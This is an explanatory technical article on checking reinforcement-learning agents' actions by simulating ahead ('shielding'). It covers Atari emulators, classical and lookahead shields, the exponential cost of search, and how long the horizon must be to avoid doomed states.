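# Checking an AI agent's actions by simulating ahead: the limits set by search cost and missing simulators

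## What it means to check an agent's actions by simulating ahead

Lookahead safety checking is a method for keeping an automated agent out of harmful situations. Before the agent acts, a separate program simulates what the action would lead to and blocks it if it finds no safe continuation. The agent may be any system that repeatedly takes in information and chooses what to do next, such as a neural network that plays a video game or the controller of a robot arm. Most of the research comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Training on rewards pushes an agent towards good results on average but gives no assurance that it will avoid rare bad ones. A separate check is one way to provide that assurance.

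Researchers call the checking component a shield. It examines each action the agent proposes and replaces any that fail a safety test. A shield that looks ahead needs a simulator. Old video games provide a very clear example of one, so much of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from them.

### States, actions and traces in a small game

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) illustrates what a shield does with Freeway, an Atari 2600 game in which the player moves a bird across a road full of traffic. At one moment the bird can safely move up or down, so the shield allows both. A little later, moving up would put the bird into a car, so the shield blocks that move and leaves the agent its other moves.

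The state of the game is everything that affects what happens next: the positions of the bird and each car, and the time remaining. An action is one input from the joystick. A policy is the agent's rule for picking its next action. A trace is one sequence of states and actions, such as bird at the kerb, up, bird in the first lane, up, bird in the second lane. The agent usually sees less than the full state. For example, an Atari agent receives the screen image, and a single image does not show which way a car is moving.

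A safety property is a rule that labels each state safe or unsafe. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 of them by hand for about thirty Atari games. Some apply to many games, such as "do not lose a life", and others to only one, such as not letting the gun overheat in the shooting game Assault. Their program works out the labels from the number of lives left, the score and the colours of particular pixels, because the console's raw memory was hard to interpret. They describe their choice of properties as highly subjective. That subjectivity affects any shield, because a shield can steer an agent away only from what somebody has marked as unsafe.

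Labels on single states can also express rules about time if the state includes the relevant history. For example, they can express the rule that an opened valve must stay open for three seconds if the state includes a counter for how long the valve has been open.

The horizon, H, is the number of steps the check simulates. Giacobbe and Kroening call it the prescience bound. They define a policy as bounded safe if, in every state where a safe trace of H steps exists, it picks an action that starts at least one such trace. In states where none exists, any action satisfies the definition. A bounded-safe agent can therefore still run into a car if the collision was already unavoidable when it came within the horizon. An inevitable violation is an unsafe state that the agent can no longer avoid, whatever actions it takes.

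The definition requires one safe trace, although the introduction to the same paper describes a stricter shield that allows an action only if all its continuations are safe. With a long horizon, the stricter rule would block almost every action in Freeway, since a bird near traffic nearly always has some sequence of moves that gets it hit by a car. One safe trace is enough because the shield runs again before the next action and can keep the agent on a safe route. This works only in games like Freeway, where the agent's moves alone determine what happens. If chance or an opponent also affects the outcome, the shield has to find a safe response to every possible chance event or opponent's move.

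### What an emulator provides

An emulator is a program that reproduces the behaviour of a machine. Most Atari research uses an open-source emulator called Stella. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduces a research platform built on Stella that passes joystick inputs to the emulator and returns the screen and the score. The Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory and accepts 18 different joystick inputs. Its games run at 60 frames a second for a human player, but the platform can run them at up to 6,000.

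Two emulator commands are useful for a safety check. One saves the emulator's whole state, including memory, registers and address counters, and the other restores it. In Freeway, a shield can save the current state, feed in "up", run the game forward for H steps while reading the safety labels, and then restore the saved state. It can do the same for every other action before the bird moves in the actual game.

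In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out that the original console had no source of randomness, so its memory contents and the joystick inputs are enough to work out the next state. Running the game forward is therefore an exact simulation, meaning that its predictions always match the environment. But an agent can score well in a fully predictable game by memorising a good sequence of inputs, so Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", a setting in which the platform sometimes repeats the previous input instead of the agent's new one. This randomness lies outside the game program, so a shield that runs only the bare game forward would simulate a slightly different environment from the one in which the agent acts.

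An emulator is one kind of simulator, which is any program that predicts what an environment does next. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a simulator as something that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, drawn at random if the environment is random. Under this definition, users don't need to understand the simulator's rules, and a simulator whose rules they can't see is called a black-box simulator. Giacobbe and Kroening treat Stella almost entirely as a black box.

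Simulators also differ in which states they will accept. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, distinguish three kinds of access:

- random access, where the user may query any state at all;
- local access, where the user may query only starting states and states that the simulator has already reached;
- online access, where the user may only go back to the start or move on.

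Random access is hard to support because a program that picks arbitrary positions for a robot arm and the objects around it will often pick impossible ones, such as one object inside another. Local access requires only that the simulator can save a state and return to it, which most simulators can do. Once the simulation is in the present state, lookahead needs only local access.

Loading the present state into the simulation is trivial in a game, because the game is itself the emulator. For a physical system, it can be the harder part of the problem. Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, notes that complex simulators contain hidden variables that nobody can measure in the real system, so there are no values to load. The correct substitute is to sample values from their probability distribution given everything observed so far, but Jiang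 adds that exact sampling is often infeasible. Because the starting state is a guess, even a simulator with perfect rules can give wrong predictions about a real system.

### Hand-written and learned simulators

Where no emulator exists, engineers can write a simulator by hand, for example a physics program that moves the joints of a robot arm according to the laws of mechanics. The simulator's state is explicit, so a user can set the arm to a given angle and run the simulation forward from there. Its predictions are only as accurate as the engineers' rules and measurements.

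A learned simulator, or world model, is trained on recorded data. Engineers don't have to write its rules, and it can fill in detail that they never specified, but its state is a long list of numbers with no stated meaning. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested how far a user can set such a state. They trained neural networks to predict the next observation in two small worlds, the board game Othello and a scene of two moving discs. They then tried to change the networks' internal numbers so that the predictions would match an altered board or a moved disc. They could read the true state from the networks well in both worlds, but with the discs this was not enough to let them set it. The directions along which they read the positions did not work for changing them, so they had to train a separate map from positions to internal numbers.

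A shield can usually look ahead despite this, because it seldom needs to place a disc at a chosen spot. It can have the model process what the agent has observed so far, copy the resulting numbers, and run the model forward from there. The predictions may still be wrong, and so may the labels, since someone must also train the model to recognise unsafe states from those numbers.

| | Emulator | Hand-written simulator | Learned simulator |
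|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | The machine's own program | Engineers' knowledge of the system | Recorded data |
| Can a user set a chosen state? | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, through named variables | Not directly |
| Match with the environment | Exact, if nothing outside the program interferes | As good as the rules and the starting values | As good as the data and the training |

### Shields built in advance and shields that look ahead

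*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) set out the classical form of shielding, which came before versions that use lookahead. A program computes the whole shield before the agent starts, using a safety property written in a formal language and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is a simplified model with finitely many states that allows for everything the real environment might do. The program combines the two into a game between the agent and the environment and finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent within this set of states.

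Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states and yields a shield that, among other things, keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. That limit isn't written into the rules but follows from them, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The shield has to plan ahead because a check of only the present level would let the valve open at 94 litres, when the tank is not yet overflowing.

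A classical shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or correct only the unsafe choices afterward. In both cases, the guarantee covers an unlimited future if the abstraction is correct. The shield is also guaranteed to interfere minimally, which means it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation according to the abstraction. Both guarantees can hold together only when the property forbids the unsafe state outright. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the property instead permits a small probability of harm, no shield can both enforce that limit and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it.

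Classical shielding requires a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that computes a shield automatically and connects it to standard training programs, but the user must still supply the model in a specialised modelling language. They generate such models automatically for one family of simple grid worlds. Building a model for other environments can take considerable effort and expertise. Giacobbe and Kroening found that complete models were unavailable for Atari games, whose rules are encoded in the cartridge's machine code, and that abstractions were hard to construct.

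The lookahead shield needs no description of the game's rules. At each step, it runs the emulator forward from the current state, searches for a safe trace of H steps, and picks the agent's most preferred action that starts one. If no action starts a safe trace, the agent's original choice stands. The shield checks only states that the game comes near.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes two drawbacks of lookahead shields. The simulation has to be available, and fast enough, while the agent is acting, whereas a classical shield does its heavy computation beforehand. A lookahead shield that simulates H steps ahead can also miss a danger whose cause lies more than H steps before the harm. The paper likens a classical shield to a lookahead shield with an infinite horizon.

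### Checking one policy and searching for a safe way out

"Simulating ahead" can refer to two tasks that require very different amounts of computation. One is to find out what a fixed policy will do. In a game without randomness, the policy produces a single trace from each starting state. Giacobbe and Kroening tested trained agents this way. They prepared 30 starting states per game by letting the game run without input for different lengths of time, then followed the agent from each state until the game ended and noted whether it ever reached an unsafe state. Doubling the length of the game doubles the work. In a random environment, the same policy can produce many traces, so the check has to estimate how likely the unsafe ones are, but the agent's own choices still add no branches.

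The other task is to find out whether any sequence of actions stays safe. Each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by the number of available actions. With only "up" and "down" available, ten steps of Freeway allow 1,024 sequences, and a fixed policy would follow one of them.

The results of the two tasks also mean different things. If the agent's own policy stays safe for H steps, then its next action starts a safe trace, which is all that bounded safety requires. If the policy runs into a car at step seven, the next action may still be safe, because a different choice at step four might avoid the crash. Only a search can settle that. The Atari shield therefore simulates the agent's own policy first and goes back to explore other actions only if that trace is unsafe. The shield built by He and colleagues relies even more on simulating the policy. It samples a limited number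 of futures in which the agent roughly follows its own policy, and considers other actions only if too many of them look unsafe. Whether people describe lookahead as practical or hopeless often depends on which of the two tasks they have in mind.

### The two limits

One limit on the method is the amount of computation that search requires. With n actions available at each step, a search over a horizon of H steps may have to examine up to n^H sequences. Bellemare and colleagues estimate that searching one second of Atari play, with all 18 inputs available at every frame, would take about 10^75 simulation steps. Mathematical proofs can establish how much computation a search must use in the worst case and which assumptions about the environment reduce it. Measurements of the computation searches use in practice are also relevant, as are studies of how long the horizon needs to be, because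 detecting a danger that appears within three steps requires a very different search from detecting one that takes hundreds.

The other limit is the lack of simulators. Few real environments have an exact copy that a shield could save and restore, and inexact simulators have a sim-to-real gap, a difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does. No proof can determine the size of that gap for a given robot or road, so the evidence has to come from comparisons of physics simulators with recorded motion, experiments in which a shield relies on a learned simulator, and the record of aircraft, cars and software agents that already use some form of lookahead without an exact copy of the world.

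## Theory: how the cost of search grows with the horizon

### From n actions to n^H sequences

Each step multiplies the number of action sequences by n, the number of available actions, so a lookahead shield may have to search n^H sequences over a horizon of H steps. These sequences form a tree with the present state at the root, a branch for each action, and a leaf at depth H for each sequence.

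A shield that can save and restore states simulates each branch only once, so it needs n + n² + … + n^H simulation steps. For the 18 joystick inputs of an Atari console, this sum is only about 6% larger than n^H, because nearly all the branches are at the bottom of the tree.

| Horizon H | Sequences (18^H) | Time at a billion sequences a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 million | 0.002 seconds |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | about an hour |
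| 15 | 6.7 × 10^18 | about 214 years |

Fifteen frames last a quarter of a second in play. The assumed rate of a billion sequences a second is generous, since the platform of Bellemare and colleagues runs at most 6,000 frames a second. A computer a thousand times faster would extend the horizon by only two steps.

Reducing n helps more. With three inputs instead of 18, a 15-step horizon has about 14 million sequences. A shield can also hold each input for five frames, so 15 frames contain three decisions and only 5,832 sequences, even with all 18 inputs. It will then miss any escape that requires changing the input during a five-frame hold.

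A search may have to try as many as n^H sequences, but it often needs far fewer. If a sequence reaches an unsafe state at its third step, the shield can discard all its continuations at once, which is 612 million sequences for 18 actions and a horizon of ten steps. The search also ends as soon as it finds one safe trace. If one sequence in a hundred is safe, trying sequences at random takes about a hundred attempts on average, however long the horizon is. The shield has to check all n^H sequences when no safe trace exists and the unsafe states all lie at the last step. The computation an Atari shield needs in practice therefore depends on how common safe traces are, as well as on n and H.

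### Why there can be fewer states than sequences

The quantity n^H is the number of action sequences, though people often describe it as the number of future states. There can be fewer states than sequences, because different sequences can end in the same state. Suppose that in Freeway the cars move regardless of what the bird does, and that each "up" or "down" moves the bird by one position. Ten moves allow 1,024 sequences, but the bird's final position depends only on how many of the moves were "up", so there are at most 11 final states. A search that recognises repeated states needs at most 110 simulation steps, while searching the whole tree takes 2,046.

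*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes this shortcut for search trees in general. When two nodes at the same depth hold the same state, the search keeps one and drops the other with everything below it. If the agent can reach only N states, no level of the tree has more than N nodes, and the size of the tree grows in proportion to N × H, where H is the horizon.

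The Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, or 1,024 bits, so its memory can be in at most 2^1024 different states, a number with 309 digits. The processor's registers raise this limit slightly. The number of action sequences, 18^H, passes 2^1024 at a horizon of 246 steps, about four seconds of play. From then on, some sequences must end with the same memory contents, but 2^1024 states are still far too many to search. Merging sequences that reach the same state helps only if the game brings them together much earlier, as Freeway does.

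An exact comparison treats two states as different even if they differ only in a small detail, such as the score, so the search explores both. An engineer who knows that the score affects neither the danger nor the rest of the game could leave it out of the comparison. With a black-box simulator, the engineer cannot be certain which parts of the state matter.

### What chance does to the tree

In a random environment, one action can lead to several next states. If each of n actions has two possible outcomes, every state has 2n branches below it, and the tree has (2n)^H leaves after H steps. With 18 actions and ten steps, that is about 3.7 × 10^15 leaves. At a billion leaves per second, searching them all would take 42 days, compared with about an hour if each action had only one outcome.

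The shield needs a safe response to every chance event, so it has to find a plan instead of a single sequence of actions. A plan assigns an action to every situation that chance might produce. If each action has two possible outcomes, a plan for H steps assigns 2^H − 1 actions, so with n actions to choose from there are n^(2^H − 1) plans. With 18 actions and five steps, that is about 10^39 plans.

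The shield can avoid listing these plans by building the tree and working backward from the leaves, marking a state as good if it is safe and at least one action leads only to good states. This takes one pass over the (2n)^H leaves. Stopping early saves less than it does in a deterministic game, because even a search that tries the right action first at every state must check both of its outcomes, and so must examine 2^H leaves.

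With the "sticky actions" of Machado and colleagues, the previous input sometimes repeats in place of the agent's new choice. The tree then has 36 branches at each state but only 18 different next states, because a repeated input has the same effect whichever new input the agent chose. Merging the duplicates removes the extra branches, but a plan must still be safe whatever happens. The old input could repeat at every step, so no plan can meet this requirement unless holding that input for all H steps is safe. If each repeat has a probability of one in four, ten repeats in a row have a probability of about one in a million. A shield that must allow for every such event may find no acceptable action, which is one reason to limit the probability of harm instead.

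### Sparse sampling

When an action has a continuous range of outcomes, nobody can build the full tree. Kearns and colleagues replace it with a random sample. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. Their algorithm is a planner, a program that chooses actions by querying a simulator, which can be a black box. Its goal is a high total reward, with a reward i steps ahead multiplied by γ^i, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A safety check fits this model if every unsafe state carries a penalty.

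The planner works as follows:

1. From the present state, it calls the simulator C times for each of the n actions, which gives nC sampled next states.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and continues down to depth H.
3. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Moving back up, it estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the C sampled next states. The value of a state is the value of its best action.
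5. At the root, it returns the action with the highest estimate.

With n actions, C samples per action and H levels, the cost grows as (nC)^H, so two actions, three samples and five levels give a tree with 6^5 = 7,776 leaves. The formula doesn't include the number of possible states because the accuracy of an average depends on the sample size and the range of the values, not on how many different states the sample could have contained. An opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country for the same reason. Kearns and colleagues show that the probability of an average being wrong by more than λ is at most e^(−λ²C/V²), where V is the largest possible total reward. Each step up the tree multiplies the errors from below by the discount factor γ, so if all the averages are accurate to within λ, the estimation error at the root stays below λ/(1 − γ) + γ^H V. Taking more samples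 reduces the first term, while the second shrinks as the tree gets deeper.

The required depth, H, is the effective horizon, the number of steps after which discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. The theorem gives formulas for the values of H and C that guarantee any desired accuracy. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.1, H is 101 and C is about 8.6 trillion, so (nC)^H has more than 1,300 digits. A user would choose much smaller values and give up the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues also found that taking fewer samples at deeper levels can reduce the running time to its square root, but it still grows exponentially.

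A guarantee about average reward has a weakness as a safety check because the samples can miss rare crashes. If an action causes a crash once in a thousand times, a sample of 100 outcomes has a 90% chance of containing no crash. A larger penalty makes rare crashes matter more, but the number of samples the theorem requires rises roughly with the square of the penalty. Discounting also reduces the weight of later crashes. At γ = 0.9, a crash 50 steps ahead counts for only half a percent of an immediate one. Kearns and colleagues note that their results extend to undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, which is closer to bounded safety.

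### One good leaf in a tree

Kearns and colleagues prove that no planner with only a black-box simulator can, in general, avoid exponential growth in the number of queries as the horizon increases. Their proof uses a tree with two actions at each state and depth H. One randomly chosen leaf gives a reward, and every other state gives nothing. A query to a state without the reward only rules out that state. A planner that is close to optimal on every such problem therefore needs a number of queries at least proportional to 2^H.

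The same tree becomes a safety problem if all the states above the leaves are safe and every leaf except the hidden one is unsafe. The shield then has to find the only safe trace, and the states above the leaves don't indicate where it is. With n actions, an exhaustive search examines half of the n^H leaves on average before finding it.

The search is hard even though this environment has no randomness during play and the simulator is exact. Merging identical states doesn't help, because every action sequence leads to a different state. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) notes that when the number of states is modest, dynamic programming, which computes the value of every state backward from the end, takes time only polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power, such as H^5,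 and is eventually far slower than 2^H. But the number of states in the hidden-leaf tree is itself exponential in H, so dynamic programming also takes exponential time there.

The lower bound also depends on the simulator being a black box. Someone who could read its program might find the location of the safe leaf there. Real environments usually offer some clues, and a series of papers examined how much good clues help.

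### Planners with informative features

A feature is a number that describes a state, or a state together with an action. For a car, features might be its speed and its distance from the car ahead. The optimal value of a state is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from there. If this value is always a weighted sum of d known features, the planner only has to find the d weights. It can then choose a good action by looking one step ahead.

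*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that this expectation is wrong in general. In its setting, the optimal value of every action in every state is exactly a weighted sum of d features, and the planner can see all the features and query any state. For large d and H, any planner that comes within 9/128 of the optimal total reward on every such problem has a worst-case expected number of queries of at least the smaller of two quantities, one exponential in d and the other growing like 2^H. The bound is therefore weak when there are only a few features.

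In their construction, one secret action is best in every state. The actions' feature vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so measuring one action reveals hardly anything about another. The differences in value also shrink with each step away from the start, and at the last step the randomness in the rewards hides them. The construction requires the number of actions to grow exponentially with the number of features, whereas a joystick with 18 inputs has a small, fixed set of actions.

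It also depends on the random rewards. Weisz and colleagues explain that earlier work by Wen and Van Roy implies that polynomially many queries are enough if the features express the action values and both transitions and rewards are deterministic. Each simulated trace either agrees with the remaining candidates for the weights or reduces the dimension of that set by at least one, and such a reduction can happen at most d times. This result would cover an exact emulator with suitable features.

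*On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) studies features that express the optimal values of states instead of actions. Its algorithm, TensorPlan, keeps a set of candidate weights for these features. It picks the candidate that predicts the highest value for the starting state and simulates traces to test it. At each state, some action must make the predicted value equal to the immediate reward plus the predicted value of what follows. If no action does, TensorPlan discards the candidate and uses that state to test all later ones.

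In fixed-horizon planning with a fixed number of actions, the number of queries is polynomial in d, the horizon H and the inverse of the permitted loss of reward. The transitions may be random, and local access to the simulator is enough. But the number of actions appears in the exponent. With 18 actions, the proved bound contains the factor H^76, which is larger than 18^H for every horizon from 2 to 127 steps. The theorem counts only queries, and the paper leaves open whether the computation between them can be polynomial.

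In a follow-up paper, Weisz, Szepesvári and György show that if the number of actions, n, is at least the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2), the worst-case number of queries again grows exponentially in that smaller quantity, even with deterministic transitions. This holds whether the features express state values, action values, or both in all reachable states. The table combines these bounds with the earlier ones.

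| The features express exactly | Environment | Number of actions | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | Deterministic transitions and rewards | Any | Polynomial |
| Action values | Deterministic transitions, random rewards | Fixed | Polynomial |
| State values | Random | Fixed | Polynomial |
| State values, action values, or both in reachable states | Deterministic transitions | At least the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2) | Exponential |
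| Both, in all states including unreachable ones | Random | Any | Polynomial, if the planner receives all features in advance |

The last row shows how demanding the favourable assumptions are. The features must give correct values even for states that can never occur, such as one with a robot arm inside a table. Weisz and colleagues remark that the reachable states in robotics often have a complicated geometry, which such features would have to encode. TensorPlan tolerates slight errors in the features, but not errors as large as those of a rough danger score based on speed and distance. The theorems therefore identify features that would let a safety check search with little compute, but they don't provide those features.

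### Monte Carlo tree search

Game-playing programs often search deep trees successfully by exploring some branches more than others. Monte Carlo tree search simulates one trace after another from the present state and uses the results so far to choose the next one. In the standard version, called UCT, each branch's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln m / m_i), where m is the number of visits to the state above and m_i is the number of visits to the branch. At each state, the next trace takes the branch with the highest score. The bonus rises while a branch goes unvisited, so the search eventually returns to it. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, use a similar score in which a neural network's move probabilities adjust the bonus.

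This works well when good traces lie near other fairly good ones, but otherwise it can be far worse than exhaustive search, as *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed. The bonus formula assumes that a branch's rewards all come from one unchanging distribution, but in a tree they depend on the choices made further down, which change as the search proceeds. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the original proofs and extended them to AlphaGo's version.

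Orseau and Munos use the example of a chain of D decisions, each between stopping and going on. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, and the reward for stopping falls by 1/D at each later decision, reaching 0 at the last. Going on all D times gives the highest reward, 1. The search finds lower rewards further along the chain, so it goes there less and less often. Orseau and Munos first analyse a variant of UCT with a larger bonus. If a state on the optimal path needs m visits before the search finds the highest reward, the state before it needs at least (m/D²)² visits. This squaring repeats along the chain, so the number of visits needed grows double-exponentially. For D = 25, this variant needs at least 2^1024 traces, while a breadth-first search of the full tree would take 2^25, or about 34 million, steps. The lower bound for standard UCT is even higher, and AlphaGo's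 version needs at least 2^2048 traces for a chain of 20 decisions with one typical setting of its bonus.

These bounds have exceptions that matter for an exact emulator. Orseau and Munos point out that the bounds don't apply when a program avoids revisiting finished traces, which it can do in a deterministic environment. For their result on AlphaGo's version, they also assume that the neural network gives both actions equal weight, but a well-trained network might favour the right one.

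The chain resembles an escape that looks worse before it gets better, as when a driver must accelerate towards heavy traffic to reach the only gap. A search guided by distance from other cars would tend to avoid that route. If each trace were only labelled safe or unsafe at its end, the search wouldn't be misled in this way, but it would have no guidance either. In the hidden-leaf tree, every branch would average zero until a trace happened to reach the safe leaf.

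### Reusing sampled states

*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) removes the branching itself. Sparse sampling draws separate next states for every action in every state, so its tree widens at each level. The new algorithm draws one set of C next states for each time step and evaluates all the actions at that step against this shared set. For each action, it weights each sampled state by the probability density of reaching that state with the action, divided by the density with which the algorithm drew it. A state therefore counts more for the actions that are more likely to reach it. Every layer has C states, so the total number of sampled states grows linearly with the horizon.

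They prove a polynomial bound for when the algorithm tries every action in a finite set and has exact values for the states in the last layer. If the weights stay bounded, the number of sampled states grows as H^5 and the number of weighting operations as H^9, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the samples by 32 and the weighting operations by 512. For exhaustive search with 18 actions, going from five steps to ten multiplies the number of action sequences by 1.9 million.

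The bound on the weights is called the overlap condition. The distribution from which the algorithm draws its shared states must give enough probability to every state an action might lead to. The largest weight may grow at most polynomially with the horizon. When the actions form a continuous range, such as steering angles, the algorithm can try only a sample of them, and two more conditions apply. Regularity means the value changes only gradually between similar actions. Action coverage means the sampling has a reasonable chance of producing an action close to the best one.

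This is consistent with the lower bound of Kearns and colleagues. Their hidden-leaf tree has 2^h states at depth h, and each is the certain result of one action in one state. Any distribution over these states must give at least one of them a probability of 2^−h or less, so the largest weight is at least 2^h and the overlap condition fails. The algorithm's basic version also needs more than a black-box simulator, because it has to calculate probability densities. For simulators that can't supply them, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman blur the predicted next states slightly, which also requires values to change gradually between neighbouring states.

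They tested the new algorithm on three simulated control tasks. In one, the planner steers an object towards a goal in a rotating frame, using eight numbers to describe the state and four to describe the action. The new algorithm took up to 0.7 seconds per decision and did as well as or better than two tree-based planners that had up to one second. On a lunar landing task, the tree planners did best with short computing times and got worse with longer ones, while the new algorithm improved and then remained stable. On a simulated robot arm, it improved on a simple controller at every setting, but they didn't compare it with a tree planner. The timings also reflect differences in implementation, because the programs were written in different languages and the new one runs in large batches suited to graphics processors. In all three tasks, they measured average reward, not how often the planner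 missed an available escape.

### Safety problems that break the conditions

Samples from one action's future are useless for judging another action if the two futures don't overlap. If a robot drops a glass, for example, no later action brings it back to the states in which the glass is whole. Rare accidents cause a similar problem. Shared samples that come mostly from normal driving may include almost no tyre failures, even though one of the actions makes a failure more likely. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman describe their method as "proposal-limited" because a poor choice of where to sample makes it spend most of its computation in the wrong regions.

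Safety labels can violate the regularity condition because they change abruptly. A car that stops just short of a wall would hit it if it braked slightly later. In a deterministic simulation, the value jumps from safe to unsafe between these two actions. Random variation in the brakes or road surface would turn the jump into a steep but continuous rise in the probability of a crash. The condition can then hold, but a steeper rise requires sampling actions more finely.

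Action coverage fails when very few actions are safe. Suppose a car can steer anywhere within a 60-degree range, and only a window of a tenth of a degree avoids a collision. If the planner draws 64 angles at random, as many actions as the new algorithm used in the rotating-frame experiment, it will miss the window about 90% of the time. It needs about 1,800 angles for a 95% chance of hitting the window, and it may face the same difficulty at the next step. An engineer who knows roughly where the safe angles lie can concentrate the samples there, but that knowledge has to come from outside the search.

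The conditions are easier to meet when the system moves smoothly, some noise is present, and many similar actions are safe, as for a vehicle with plenty of room around it. A simple search also finds a safe trace quickly in these situations. When only a narrow range of actions is safe, a shield may have to search exhaustively over a short horizon or check a single backup policy, such as braking, which adds no branches to the search tree.

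## Theory: how far ahead a safety check must look

A short horizon keeps the search small, but it can let an agent enter a trap even when the simulator is perfect. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a robot near two vats of acid. The robot's safety check, called a shield, simulates two steps ahead, which is enough to keep it out of the first vat. A conveyor belt carries anything that boards it into the second vat, but that vat is more than two steps away when the robot reaches the belt, so the shield doesn't stop the robot from boarding.

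Suppose the robot gets on the belt at step one, cannot get off, and falls into the acid at step six. Getting on starts a safe trace of two steps, so the shield allows it. The shield keeps finding safe traces until the acid is two steps away, and by then no action helps. The policy still satisfies bounded safety throughout, because any action is acceptable once no safe trace exists. A horizon of six steps would have kept the robot off the belt.

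Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every sequence of actions from it eventually reaches an unsafe state. A shorter word for such a state is doomed. The robot is doomed on every square of the belt because, once it boards, it can't avoid falling into the acid. Engineers can label the acid as unsafe in advance, but they usually can't label the doomed states, because that requires knowing how the environment behaves.

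### A car approaching a wall

A car drives at its top speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a wall across a straight road. Ten times a second, it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Braking slows it by 6 m/s every second, so it needs five seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is 15 m/s, so it travels 75 metres before stopping. If it is less than 75 metres from the wall at top speed, it can't avoid a crash.

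A shield with a horizon of 20 steps simulates two seconds ahead. In two seconds of braking, the car covers 48 metres and slows to 18 m/s. The shield therefore finds a safe trace as long as the wall is more than 48 metres away, although the car needs 75 metres to stop. If the car starts to brake only at 48 metres, it hits the wall at 18 m/s. The table lists these figures for other horizons.

| Horizon | Sequences of three choices | Distance at which the last safe trace disappears | Speed at the wall if braking starts there |
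|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 59,049 | 27 m | 24 m/s |
| 20 steps | 3.5 billion | 48 m | 18 m/s |
| 30 steps | 2.1 × 10^14 | 63 m | 12 m/s |
| 40 steps | 1.2 × 10^19 | 72 m | 6 m/s |
| 50 steps | 7.2 × 10^23 | 75 m | 0 m/s |

At a billion sequences a second, searching all the sequences in the last row would take about 23 million years.

The Atari shield of Giacobbe and Kroening would do worse than the table suggests, because it lets the agent's original choice stand when it finds no safe trace. If the agent always chooses to hold its speed, such a shield with a 20-step horizon makes it brake for one step at most. After that, no safe trace is left, so the shield lets the agent hold its speed and the car hits the wall at almost 30 m/s. A shield with a short horizon therefore needs a better fallback than the agent's original choice.

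### Why safe steps don't add up to lasting safety

When a shield finds a safe trace of H steps and the agent takes the first step, H − 1 steps remain. The next check again needs a safe trace of H steps, but the old trace may not be extendable, because its last state may be safe yet lead inevitably to an unsafe one.

Thomas and colleagues close this gap for environments without randomness by assuming that there is a number H* such that every doomed state leads to an unsafe one within H* steps, whatever the agent does. A horizon of H* + 1 steps is then long enough. The first step of a safe trace takes the agent to a new state, and the remaining H* steps show that this state isn't doomed, since a doomed state would have led to an unsafe one by then. From any state that isn't doomed, at least one action leads to another state that isn't doomed, so the next check will also find a safe trace. An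 agent that starts in a state that isn't doomed can therefore stay safe forever.

For the car, H* is 50, because a doomed car hits the wall within five seconds even if it brakes. Thomas and colleagues also use a car's stopping time as an upper limit on how far ahead an agent needs to plan. The limit depends on the vehicle and the road. If a wet road halves the braking force, stopping takes ten seconds, or 100 steps, and the number of sequences rises to about 5 × 10^47. Making twenty decisions a second instead of ten enlarges the search by the same amount, even though the car still stops in five seconds.

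In some environments H* is far longer. Giacobbe and Kroening give the example of the Atari game Bowling, where a bad throw makes a miss inevitable hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins. In other environments no finite H* exists. A car without brakes that is rolling towards a cliff will eventually go over it, but the slower it rolls, the more steps this takes, so no fixed number of steps covers every possible speed.

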